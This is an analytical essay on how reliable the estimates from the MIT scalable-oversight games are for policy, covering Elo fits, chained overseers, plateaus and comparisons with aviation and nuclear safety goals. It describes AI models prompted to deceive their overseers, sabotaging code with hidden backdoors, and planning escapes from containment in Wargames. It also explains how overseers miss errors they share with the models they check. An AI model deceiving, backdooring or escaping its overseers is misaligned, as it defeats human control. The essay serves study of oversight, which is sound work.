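# How much weight simplified simulation estimates of AI oversight failure should carry in policy

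## Why policy asks for a probability that oversight fails

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. For example, a programmer might read code that a model wrote before running it, or a second AI model might watch the first one's actions and alert a person when something looks suspicious. Since 2025 researchers have tried to estimate how often such oversight would fail if the AI system were more capable than its overseer. In the best-known attempt, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran simplified games between AI models. They calculated that oversight would succeed between about 9 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the game, at one chosen gap in ability. Advocates of AI regulation now cite such figures, and governments have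 to decide how much weight to give them. Governments have had to make similar decisions about models of climate damage, epidemics and reactor accidents.

Checking an AI system's work gets harder as the system becomes more capable. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision becomes harder when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. A junior accountant auditing a brilliant one, for example, will catch arithmetic slips but miss a well-built fraud. Some of the systems that worry researchers would likewise be trying to get past the overseer, and a system that can model the reviewer's blind spots can target them.

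Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise more capable AI systems. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. In nested scalable oversight, each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that weak language models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but that the method failed when the gap grew too large. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors run the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that spotting a problem does not prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists quantifying the reliability of nested oversight as an open task and gives the MIT paper as the example.

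### What the number has to specify

Safety engineers usually define a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. A "30 per cent chance that oversight fails" gives only the likelihood, without specifying the system, the overseer, what counts as failure, or the time period.

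The probability can change a great deal depending on which failure it refers to. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a staff proposal to the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set separate benchmarks for two reactor failures: less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation for damage to the reactor core, and a limit ten times stricter for a large early release of radioactivity. A plant can suffer core damage without such a release. Similarly, an overseer can miss a flaw in a piece of code without anyone losing control of anything, so the probability of missing a flaw can't be used as the probability of losing control.

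The period matters just as much. Engels and colleagues give the arithmetic. Suppose an occasion for failure comes round at regular intervals of length τ, every occasion carries the same chance p of a permanent loss of control, and surviving one does not change the odds on the next. The chance of still being in control after time t is then

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

With p at 1 per cent and one occasion a year, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 69 years. With one occasion a month, it falls that far in less than six years.

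### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators wanted numerical measures of risk long before AI. Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, that US reactor licensing in its early decades never directly answered how safe was safe enough. Officials relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards asked the agency to consider numerical goals. The committee conceded that engineering judgement would often remain the main or only basis for a decision, but it wanted the numbers as "yardsticks" for that judgement. In 1987 it argued that staff and industry would decide more consistently with goals and risk analysis than without them.

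Engels and colleagues appeal to this tradition on their first page, pointing out that other dangerous technologies have quantitative safety standards. They write that the United States "requires" aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year.

The documents they cite present these figures as goals, not requirements. The aviation figure comes from *Aviation Safety* (2023), a progress report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set a target of no more than 0.94 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. This is a goal for the agency's own programmes, not a condition that an aircraft must meet. It counts fatal accidents rather than deaths and covers only general aviation, roughly civil flying outside the airlines. Airlines had a separate target of fewer than 4.9 deaths per 100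 million people on board. The reactor figure comes from Travers's proposal, where he calls it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" and repeats the Commission's policy that the safety goals "are not limits, but goals". The NRC had tried a similar figure as a design objective in 1983 and dropped it from the final policy in 1986.

These two examples set a precedent for using numbers as targets. Travers adds that the goals should not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. The examples therefore don't support permitting or forbidding an AI system based on a single estimated probability.

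### Where a number can come from

The simplest way to estimate a probability of failure is to use observed frequencies. The FAA counted 81 fatal general aviation accidents between October 2022 and March 2023, a rate of 0.65 per 100,000 flight hours, which was well below the target. This works because small aircraft crash often enough for a rate to be calculated. Scalable oversight has no comparable record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Touzet and colleagues cite the lack of historical data as one reason AI risk remains so uncertain.

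A model can substitute for the missing record. Engineers calculate the chance of a rare accident from the observable failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and from equations that link those failures. The MIT estimate also comes from a model, which combines win rates from games with assumptions about how skill grows.

There is also expert judgement, but AI experts disagree widely. Engels and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability of losing control negligible, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei puts it at 10 to 20 per cent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. The International AI Safety Report 2026 contains the same caution that views vary widely, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

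Working safety figures tend to mix these sources. Under airliner design guidance, each "catastrophic failure condition", a fault that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the derivation, which dates back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, or 1 per 10 million flight hours. Then they assumed that an airliner had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 1 in 10 million equally among them.

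Engineers still use a figure that came from an accident rate, a rough judgement and a convenient round number. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed to meet it, along with other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. One of those rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. The agency also warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

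### What a simplified model leaves uncertain

A stylized model, such as the MIT oversight games, deliberately keeps a few features of a system and leaves out the rest. This simplicity lets other people follow the model, rerun it and find out which assumption most affects the result. But it leaves two kinds of doubt, and error bars usually cover only one.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which values to put into a model's equations, while structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right equations, variables and links. Cael and colleagues (2022) observe in *Climate nonlinearities* that modellers often ignore structural uncertainty because it is harder to measure.

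In an invented example, researchers test an overseer at four levels of general ability and score its skill at catching faults. Two formulas describe the scores. One is a straight line, 3 + 9.2x, where x is the ability level. The other, 100(1 − e^(−x/8)), levels off towards 100.

| Ability level | Measured skill | Straight line | Levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 22 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
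| 3 | 31 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 39 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 8 | not tested | 76.6 | 63.2 |
| 12 | not tested | 113.4 | 77.7 |

At levels 1 to 4, where the tests were run, the line and the curve always differ by less than a point, so the data cannot distinguish them if each measurement could be off by a point or two. At level 12, the line predicts an overseer skill of 113.4, and the curve predicts 36 points less. If the system under oversight has a skill of 95 on the same scale, the overseer is well ahead according to the line and well behind according to the curve. Repeating the tests at levels 1 to 4 would give a more precise slope for the line and narrow the error bars around 113.4, but it would not show that the line still holds at level 12.

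Engels and colleagues fit each game's results with either a straight line or a line that flattens at one or both ends. They choose the shape with the lowest Akaike information criterion, a statistical score equal to 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fit. A straight line has two parameters and a line with an upper plateau has three. If the plateau begins beyond the strongest model in the experiment, both shapes fit the data equally well, and the straight line scores 2 points lower only because it has one fewer parameter. The criterion is a sensible way to describe the existing data, but it gives no information about where a plateau might start.

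The same thing happens with real data. Cael and colleagues fitted six versions of a simple climate equation to the temperature record from 1850 to 2020. The best-supported version received 45 per cent of the probability, and the other five shared the rest. Under one emissions scenario, uncertainty about which version to use added roughly twice as much spread to the projected temperature for 2100 as uncertainty about the best version's parameters.

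Structural doubt also includes whatever the modellers left out. Travers calls this completeness uncertainty and treats it as a kind of model uncertainty that deserves its own name. The reactor goals in his proposal exclude sabotage, on the ground that there was no basis for measuring its risk. A saboteur, unlike a pump, picks the moment when a failure will do most harm, and an AI system trying to defeat its overseer might do the same. The reactor figures therefore leave out the threat most like the one in the oversight games.

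Validation means testing a model against observations not used to build it. Years of airline service have come close to validating the billion-to-one design figure, at least when combined with the other rules. In the invented example, validation would require a test at level 8 or level 12.

Until someone runs that test, the 113.4 is a projection of what would follow if the stated assumptions held. To turn it into a forecast of what will happen, someone has to claim that the line will continue and give reasons for thinking so. Readers easily forget that such a number depends on assumptions, particularly when someone takes it from a paper and quotes it in a speech.

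### Three uses of a number

A government with an estimate of the probability that oversight fails can compare it with a threshold, or use it to rank options or decide what to measure next. The estimate must meet very different standards for each use.

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which a rule forbids or requires some action. Some laws and codes already oblige AI developers to assess severe risks, and Touzet and colleagues outline how a threshold could build on this. Developers would model the risks of their systems, and regulators would compare the results with tolerance levels set in advance. Touzet and colleagues argue that capability test scores cannot replace these risk estimates, because the scores are inputs to a risk model and are not expressed in terms of likelihood and harm. Thresholds are the most demanding use of an estimate because the decision depends on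 its absolute size. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million depending on the choice of equation, regulators cannot tell whether the risk exceeds the limit.

Ranking options requires less accuracy, because an estimate that is ten times too high for every option leaves their order intact. When senior NRC staff reviewed the trial safety goals in 1985, they judged risk analysis very valuable for setting regulatory priorities, though they wanted it used alongside traditional safety reviews. The practical advice in the MIT paper is mostly about ranking, with the model used to choose how many steps a chain of overseers should have. Errors in a model's structure can still change the ranking. In the invented example, paying for a more capable overseer looks like much better value on the line than on the curve.

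The least demanding use is to decide what to measure next. Travers recommends sensitivity studies, in which analysts vary the uncertain inputs and assumptions to see which move the result most. For the overseer in the table, the obvious next step is a test at ability level 8, where the two formulas already differ by 13 points. That test is worth running even if one trusts neither estimate (76.6 or 63.2).

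## How the MIT oversight games produce a failure rate

The MIT estimate starts with language models playing games against one another. Engels and colleagues turned the results into ratings, related the ratings to the models' general ability, and calculated how well a chain of overseers would do against a system much stronger than the first overseer. Everything after the games is calculation, and it depends on assumptions that the games do not test. Engels and colleagues published the paper in April 2025 and revised it in October for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

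### Four games between Guard and Houdini

In each game, a model playing the overseer, called the Guard, faces a model playing Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight. Only one side can win. The researchers used 14 models available by early 2025, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every model played both roles, making 196 pairings.

In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy, five villagers play the Guards and one Mafia player plays Houdini. The Mafia player removes a villager each night, and each day the survivors talk and then vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, who wins by surviving until only one villager is left.

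In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The Guard is the judge and wins by picking the correct answer. If the question is about an article, the judge cannot read the article and has to rely on what the debaters say. The main results come from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a test set built around common misconceptions.

In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer on some rare input. The Guard reads the altered program five times and decides by majority vote whether someone has tampered with it.

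Wargames takes place at a fictional AI company in 2028. Houdini plays the company's main AI system and the Guard plays its monitor. They submit written plans for each of five simulated months, and a third language model, the Narrator, decides what happens. Houdini wins by escaping containment. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused to play so often that the researchers left it out of this game.

Of the four games, Wargames has the lowest success rate and the weakest link to anything observable. Its result depends on another model's opinion of which plan would have worked, whereas a Debate question has a right answer and anyone can run an altered program to see whether it misbehaves. The researchers also changed the Wargames rules during the study. They limited Houdini to five actions a turn and told the Narrator to be strict, because they wanted Houdini's scores to rise with general ability.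 They report that the changes made no significant difference, and they kept them.

### From win rates to Elo scores

A table of 196 win rates is hard to extend to models that have not played. The researchers therefore summarised it with Elo scores, a rating first used in chess, in which the gap between two players gives the expected chance that one beats the other. Each model gets two scores per game, one as Guard (E_G) and one as Houdini (E_H). The Guard's chance of winning is

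p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard with a score of 1,000 trails a Houdini with 1,200 by 200 points. Dividing 200 by 400 gives 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, so the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 3.16), or 24 per cent. Its chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and one in 11 when it trails by 400 points.

A computer searches for the set of scores whose predicted win rates best match the observed ones. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 points to every score leaves them unchanged.

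Reducing 196 win rates to 28 Elo scores loses some information. A Guard might be unusually good at catching one particular Houdini, for instance because the same company trained both, and a single score cannot show that. The researchers put confidence intervals on the scores by resampling the data 200 times. Those intervals account for luck in the games played, but not for the possibility that an Elo score is a poor description of skill at oversight.

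### From general ability to skill at a game

To draw conclusions about stronger systems, Engels and colleagues needed to know how game scores change with a model's general ability. They measured that ability with Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Its ratings also use the Elo scale, so a model 400 points ahead of another should win about 10 of 11 comparisons. The 14 models had ratings from about 1,100 to about 1,380.

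People may prefer an answer because it is friendly or nicely laid out, so a model can gain rating points without becoming more capable. The researchers acknowledge this and call the ratings a reasonable but imperfect proxy.

They then assumed that skill at any game follows a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a player cannot play at all. A toddler who can't make legal chess moves loses every game, and a slightly brighter toddler does too. Above some higher level there is nothing left to gain, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. Between the plateaus, the researchers assume a straight line. If g is general ability and E(g) is the score at the game, then

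- E(g) = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

The slope α is how many game points a model gains for each extra point of general ability. If α is 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general ability has 50 more game points.

The researchers checked this shape on a game unrelated to oversight. In Counting-to-21, two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. Weak models scored uniformly badly, often because their programs broke the rules. Scores then rose with general ability and levelled off once the programs played perfectly. A few weak models did better than the curve predicted when they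 went first, which the researchers attributed to flaws in the Chatbot Arena ratings.

The test shows that the shape can occur in a game chosen because its perfect strategy is simple enough for a good model to find. Nobody knows a perfect strategy for Mafia or for spotting tampered code, so the Counting-to-21 results can't be used to estimate where the upper plateau lies in those games, or whether any model is near it.

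The Akaike criterion determined whether each oversight game's fit included a plateau. Under this criterion, an extra parameter is justified only if it makes the data at least about 2.7 times as likely, so with 14 models spread over less than 300 rating points, a plateau would have to be fairly obvious to be included.

The fitted slopes differ considerably between games. In Mafia and Wargames, both roles improve with general ability, and Guards improve faster. In Debate, Guards improve while Houdinis stay roughly level. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improve steeply while Guards barely change. Guards start well ahead there because weak models struggle to write a successful backdoor, but the lead shrinks as models improve.

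Engels and colleagues conclude from these slopes that a good oversight method should favour the overseer from the start, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than the system under oversight. This advice depends only on comparing the slopes, which they measured directly over the range of models tested.

### Chaining the steps

The last stage of the calculation applies these lines to nested scalable oversight. Suppose the final system is Δ points above the first Guard in general ability, and the chain has n steps. The researchers divide the gap equally, so that each Guard faces a Houdini that is Δ/n points stronger. If the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the Guard for the next step. The fitted lines give both players' game scores, and the Elo formula gives the Guard's chance. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product

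P(n) = p(G₁, H₁) × p(G₂, H₂) × … × p(Gₙ, Hₙ)

where G₁ and H₁ are the Guard's and Houdini's game scores at the first step, and so on.

One of the paper's own examples shows why the number of steps matters. The general gap is 500 points, and both lines have a slope of 1. When the two players have equal general ability, the Guard is 200 points ahead at the game. Houdini's lead at each step is therefore 500/n − 200, and the formulas give these results:

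| Number of steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Shorter steps make each game easier for the Guard, but they also add games that it must win. Two steps are best here. The Guard's lead can never exceed 200 points, so even with extremely short steps it would win each game only 76 per cent of the time, and over enough games it would almost always lose at least one.

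There is no simple general formula for the best number of steps, so the researchers calculate P(n) for chains of one to 20 steps, and for longer ones if the success rate is still rising, and keep the highest result. Their success rates therefore assume that the developer has picked the chain length that works best in the model.

They do find simple answers in extreme cases. If the game favours Guards overwhelmingly and both slopes are 1, the chance of failure at each step is tiny, and the total is roughly n times that chance. Minimising the total gives

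n = Δ × ln(10) / 400

which is one step for about every 174 points of general ability. A gap of 1,500 points would need eight or nine steps. If instead Houdini has the advantage between equally able players, a single step is best. Shorter steps still raise the Guard's chance at each one, but never as far as even odds, and the gain does not make up for the extra games that the Guard has to win.

Between these extremes, a chain of several steps raised the chance of success from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent in some of the settings the researchers tried. But they chose those settings to explore the equations, and none of the four actual games comes close to that result at the gap they report.

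The product formula also assumes, without any experimental test in the paper, that a Houdini that has lost one game can serve as a trustworthy Guard in the next. But losing a game of Mafia does not change a language model. In a real chain, the overseer's judgements would have to change the stronger system, probably through training, and that training would have to work. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated only single steps of oversight and that their games do not carry over directly to several steps.

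They also warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or cancel. A Guard might win its game and still leave a subtle flaw in the system it promotes, which would make the next step harder than the formula assumes. If instead the same few hard cases defeat every Guard, the failures would tend to happen together, and the whole chain would succeed more often than the product suggests. There is some evidence that models share weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Shared mistakes are also a problem within a single step, since an overseer is likely to miss an error it would have made itself.

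### Success rates at a 400-point gap

To get the headline figures, Engels and colleagues put each game's fitted lines into the product formula, with the final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The conference version reports the four success rates, and each failure rate is 100% minus the success rate.

| Game | How scores change with general ability | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
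|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Guards barely change, Houdinis improve quickly | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Both improve, Guards faster | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The April version had 51.4 per cent for Debate and 9.8 per cent for Wargames, so the revision barely changed either end of the range. The success rate falls further in most of the games as the gap widens.

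Oversight does so badly in Mafia and Wargames, even though Guards improve faster than Houdinis in both, because the first Guard has not improved at all. It is the weakest model in the chain, while the final Houdini benefits from all 400 extra points. Faster improvement helps only the later Guards, and the chain reaches them only if the earlier ones succeed, so the best number of steps in these two games rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range a single step is best, because by then Houdinis have overtaken Guards of equal ability.

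Much of Debate's apparent safety advantage over Mafia in the table, about fourfold, comes from how the games are scored. A judge who flips a coin between two answers will be right half the time, so Debate's 51.7 per cent is less than two points better than chance. It stays near one half at wider gaps because Houdinis hardly improve at Debate, and even a final system 400 points stronger is not a much harder opponent than a weak one.

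Engels and colleagues explain the Debate figure this way and add that random players almost never win the other three games. This last claim seems wrong for Mafia. The villagers get two votes before only one of them is left. If each vote removed a surviving player at random, they would catch the Mafia player in 47 per cent of games that begin at night and 38 per cent of games that begin by day. The reported 13.5 per cent is much lower. A rate below chance is possible because a persuasive Mafia player can talk villagers into voting out an innocent player. But villagers who knew they were so badly outmatched could apparently do better by drawing lots, and the Elo formula cannot account for that.

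The 400-point gap is also larger than any between a Guard and a Houdini in the experiments, because the weakest and strongest of the 14 models were only about 275 points apart. Splitting the gap into several steps makes each contest more like the ones the models played, but even a chain that began with the weakest model tested would end about 125 points above the strongest.

The researchers covered that distance by extending the straight lines and assuming that no score levels off, although their own curve has a plateau at each end. The four percentages are therefore projections, and they have the same problem as the invented overseer, whose skill might not have continued along a line. How much the failure rate changes when the lines bend has to be calculated separately.

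### Prompted deception and realistic tests

Engels and colleagues prompted every Houdini to be deceptive. They would have preferred models trained to behave adversarially over time, but many of the 14 were proprietary, so they could not retrain them. They note that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. The Guards were also prompted and had no special training in catching deception, though a company that relied on such overseers would presumably train them. It's hard to say which side would gain more from training, so the lack of it could make the estimated failure rate too high or too low.

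The Mafia results are also limited because they all come from games with five villagers and one Mafia player. Games with two Mafia players could have tested collusion between AI systems, and games with villagers of mixed strength could have shown whether one strong overseer can make up for several weak ones. The researchers expect that changes like these could alter the slopes, which the later calculation depends on.

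The MIT researchers consider more realistic tests the most important next step. Their suggestions include testing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and AI control, a set of safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get round them. They write that the success rate from such tests would give an estimate of the chance that a powerful AI system escapes human control, which they call the Compton constant. They do not claim that Mafia or Wargames already provides this estimate.

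## How the failure rate changes when the model's assumptions change

The MIT success rates come from a short formula, so anyone can change one assumption and recalculate them. Some changes barely affect the result, while others turn a chain of overseers that usually fails into one that usually works.

### The 400-point gap lies outside the data

The models in the MIT experiments had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the researchers had to extrapolate to a 400-point gap. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top text score on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), at 1,506. That is 129 points above the strongest model in the experiments and 403 above the weakest. Researchers could therefore test the paper's weakest Guard against a Houdini about 400 points stronger and see whether the straight-line fits still hold at that gap.

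Old and new ratings are only roughly comparable. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began filtering out voters with anomalous patterns in September 2025, and in May 2026 it started counting votes from a new kind of contest with longer and harder prompts. The scale may have drifted too. Google's Gemma 2 9B was rated 1,192 in the MIT paper, and a retuned version was rated 1,280 in September 2026. Retuning may account for much of that difference, but any upward drift would mean today's best models are less than 129 points beyond the tested range. On the other hand, Arena has since added newer models, including a version of Google's Gemini 4, which may have raised the top score.

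Arena points may also understate the differences that matter for oversight. A 129-point lead means people prefer the newer model's answer about 68 per cent of the time. Someone comparing two good answers to an everyday question may not notice an ability that would help a model hide a flaw in code. If so, a point at the top of the scale represents a bigger gain in deceptive skill than a point lower down, and the slopes measured on weaker models would be too shallow for stronger ones.

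### The Guard's head start

The Guard's head start is its lead at a game over a Houdini of equal general ability. To show how much it matters, the table assumes that the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that each player gains one game point per point of general ability. With a head start of h points and a chain of n steps, Houdini's lead at each step is 400/n − h. The table gives the success rate for the best chain length in each case, first with straight lines and then with lines that level off.

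| Guard's head start | Final Houdini's game score minus first Guard's | Straight lines | Guards never improve | Houdinis level off halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 24.0% |
| 200 | 200 | 25.0% | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| 400 | 0 | 57.7% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 600 | −200 | 82.6% | 76.0% | 90.9% |

When both lines are straight with a slope of 1, changing only the overseer's head start moves the success rate from 9 to 83 per cent. These rows do not correct the MIT figures, because none of the four games has both slopes equal to 1. But the head start is partly a design choice. A developer could increase it, for example, by letting the overseer see the other system's working or by giving the overseer more time.

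The success rate also depends on the size of the gap. With a head start of 200, narrowing the gap from 400 points to the 274 that the experiments covered raises the rate from 25 to 40 per cent.

The success rate also depends on the slope, which is the number of game points Houdinis gain per point of general ability. With a head start of 400, oversight succeeds 58 per cent of the time if the slope is 1, 32 per cent if it is 1.5 and 77 per cent if it is 0.5. Engels and colleagues estimated each slope from no more than 14 models, and in Wargames the Houdini scores fit their line much less closely than the Guard scores do. The success rate for Wargames, the lowest of the four, therefore depends on one of the less certain slopes.

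### When the lines level off

The last two columns of the table replace the straight lines with plateaus. If Guards never improve, success falls by less than eight percentage points in every row. The best chains here have only one or two steps, so at most one game involves a Guard other than the first. If Houdinis stop improving halfway, at 200 points above the first Guard in general ability, success rises by 8 to 25 percentage points.

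In these examples, assuming straight lines makes oversight look worse than assuming that both sides eventually level off. This may not hold for Mafia or Wargames, where longer chains rely on the Guards improving faster and a plateau for Guards would hurt oversight more.

A Houdini plateau seems most likely in the game Backdoor Code. Engels and colleagues found that more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but Guards were just as likely to catch a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. The steep Houdini line in this game therefore reflects skill at writing sabotage that runs, with no sign of growing skill at hiding it. The line should flatten once models write working backdoors nearly every time, because they will have little room left to improve. This means the 10 per cent oversight success rate for Backdoor Code is probably too low, unless models well beyond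 the tested range also get better at concealment.

### Steps that fail together

The chain formula multiplies the success rates of the steps, which is correct only if the steps are independent. With a head start of 400, two steps that each have a 76 per cent chance of success give 58 per cent overall. If both steps fail on exactly the same occasions, the chain succeeds 76 per cent of the time. If they never fail on the same occasion, the two 24 per cent failure rates add up and success falls to 52 per cent. The games measured only single steps, so they cannot show where in this range a real chain would lie.

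The range widens quickly as chains get longer. With ten steps and the same head start, the Guard wins each step 89 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the Guard wins the whole chain 31 per cent of the time, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from zero to 89 per cent.

Dependence between steps also affects how many steps are best. If the steps are independent, two are best in this example and ten are much worse. If failures always coincide, ten are better than two, because each extra step makes every game easier and adds no new way to fail. The paper's practical advice on chain length is therefore less secure than its comparison of slopes.

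### Multiplying towards failure or towards safety

Suppose an analyst knows nothing about five independent events and gives each a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent. The calculated chance of disaster is therefore about 97 per cent if the events are safeguards that must all hold to prevent it, but about 3 per cent if they are steps that must all occur to cause it. The analyst knows equally little in both cases, so the results differ only because of how the problem is set out.

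The MIT chain has the first structure. The second is common in estimates of AI catastrophe, and Bates (2022) used it in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* to estimate a risk of 1.6 per cent. Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked about six steps to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broadly human-level abilities or better. For each step, respondents were supposed to assume that the earlier steps had already happened.

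| Step, once someone has invented AGI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

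These averages multiply to 18.7 per cent. Bates argued that this figure hides how much the respondents disagreed. Using a method from research on why nobody has detected alien civilisations, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes a product tiny, and the other answers can't offset it because none can exceed 100 per cent. About half of the products were below 3 per cent, while around 5 per cent of them were 50 per cent or higher.

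The 1.6 per cent figure is a geometric mean of odds, an average that is strongly affected by very small values. The ordinary average of the same products is about 9.6 per cent. For many decisions the ordinary average is the better summary. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 50 per cent, someone insuring against the disaster should plan for about 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of odds is 3 per cent.

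Random mixing also treats each person's six answers as unrelated, though someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. If an optimist answers 20 per cent to all six questions and a pessimist answers 90 per cent, their own overall estimates average 27 per cent. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the average to 3 per cent, because most mixtures contain several of the optimist's answers. When readers raised this problem, Bates recalculated with each respondent's answers kept together, and the geometric figure rose to 2.3 per cent and the ordinary average to 17.3 per cent.

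Other readers objected to the six-step chain itself, because disaster might come by routes it leaves out. People also tend to give middling probabilities for each step, perhaps without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and six middling probabilities multiply to a small number. Bates acknowledges that he found only one structural model of AI risk to work from, and that it covers a single AGI. People could contain one such system and still fail to contain the next.

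This objection applies equally to the MIT chain, but in the opposite direction. A company whose chain of overseers fails may have other safeguards, which would also have to fail before a disaster could happen. In the two-step example, the chain fails 42 per cent of the time. An independent safeguard that stops half of those failures would cut the risk to 21 per cent. But if ten companies each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be 91 per cent. A realistic model would need to account for both the additional safeguards and the number of companies, and neither the MIT games nor Bates's survey provides the numbers for that.

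### A gap that changes over time

The MIT formula takes the gap in ability as given. In reality the gap depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how quickly oversight methods improve with them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modelled this as a race in which AI systems do the research on both sides. If A is AI capability and S is oversight capability, they grow at the rates

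- dA/dt = c A^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ
- dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

Here θ is the fixed share of research labour that goes to oversight, and k converts capability into labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up capability research, and β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. λ_S and β_S measure the same things for oversight research, and c and c_S are constants.

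In the long run, the outcome depends on whether λ_S − β_S is larger or smaller than λ − β. Li and colleagues use illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Suppose λ_S is also 1.40. If β_S is 1.2, the difference for oversight is 0.2, and oversight keeps falling further behind even if it gets 90 per cent of the labour. If β_S is 0.9, the difference is 0.5, and oversight eventually pulls ahead even with only 1 per cent. The share of labour determines the final ratio only when the two differences are equal.

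Spending a larger share of the budget on oversight can still change how far oversight gets by a given date and how much time people have to intervene. Li and colleagues say that their numbers are not forecasts, and that using the ratio of S to A as a measure of adequate oversight is itself an assumption. Nobody has measured λ_S or β_S, although they appear to matter at least as much as the budget in the model.

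The growth model's predictions are sensitive to its structure. With these illustrative values, AI capability becomes infinite within a finite time. Li and colleagues analysed the capability equation separately and found that adding any fixed delay between inventing an improvement and using it, however short, removed this result.

### Role-play, training and real behaviour

These calculations all assume that the games measure something relevant to real oversight. That is most doubtful for Wargames, where the escapes are only written plans that another model judges. When Engels and colleagues first presented the game, they noted that planning a breakout or its containment differs significantly from reality. They also called the results promising for oversight, because Guards improved faster than Houdinis. The revised paper gives the 9.4 per cent success rate in its abstract and describes all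 four games as simplified. Both accounts fit the same data, because the first is about how fast each side improves and the second is about the success rate at a particular gap.

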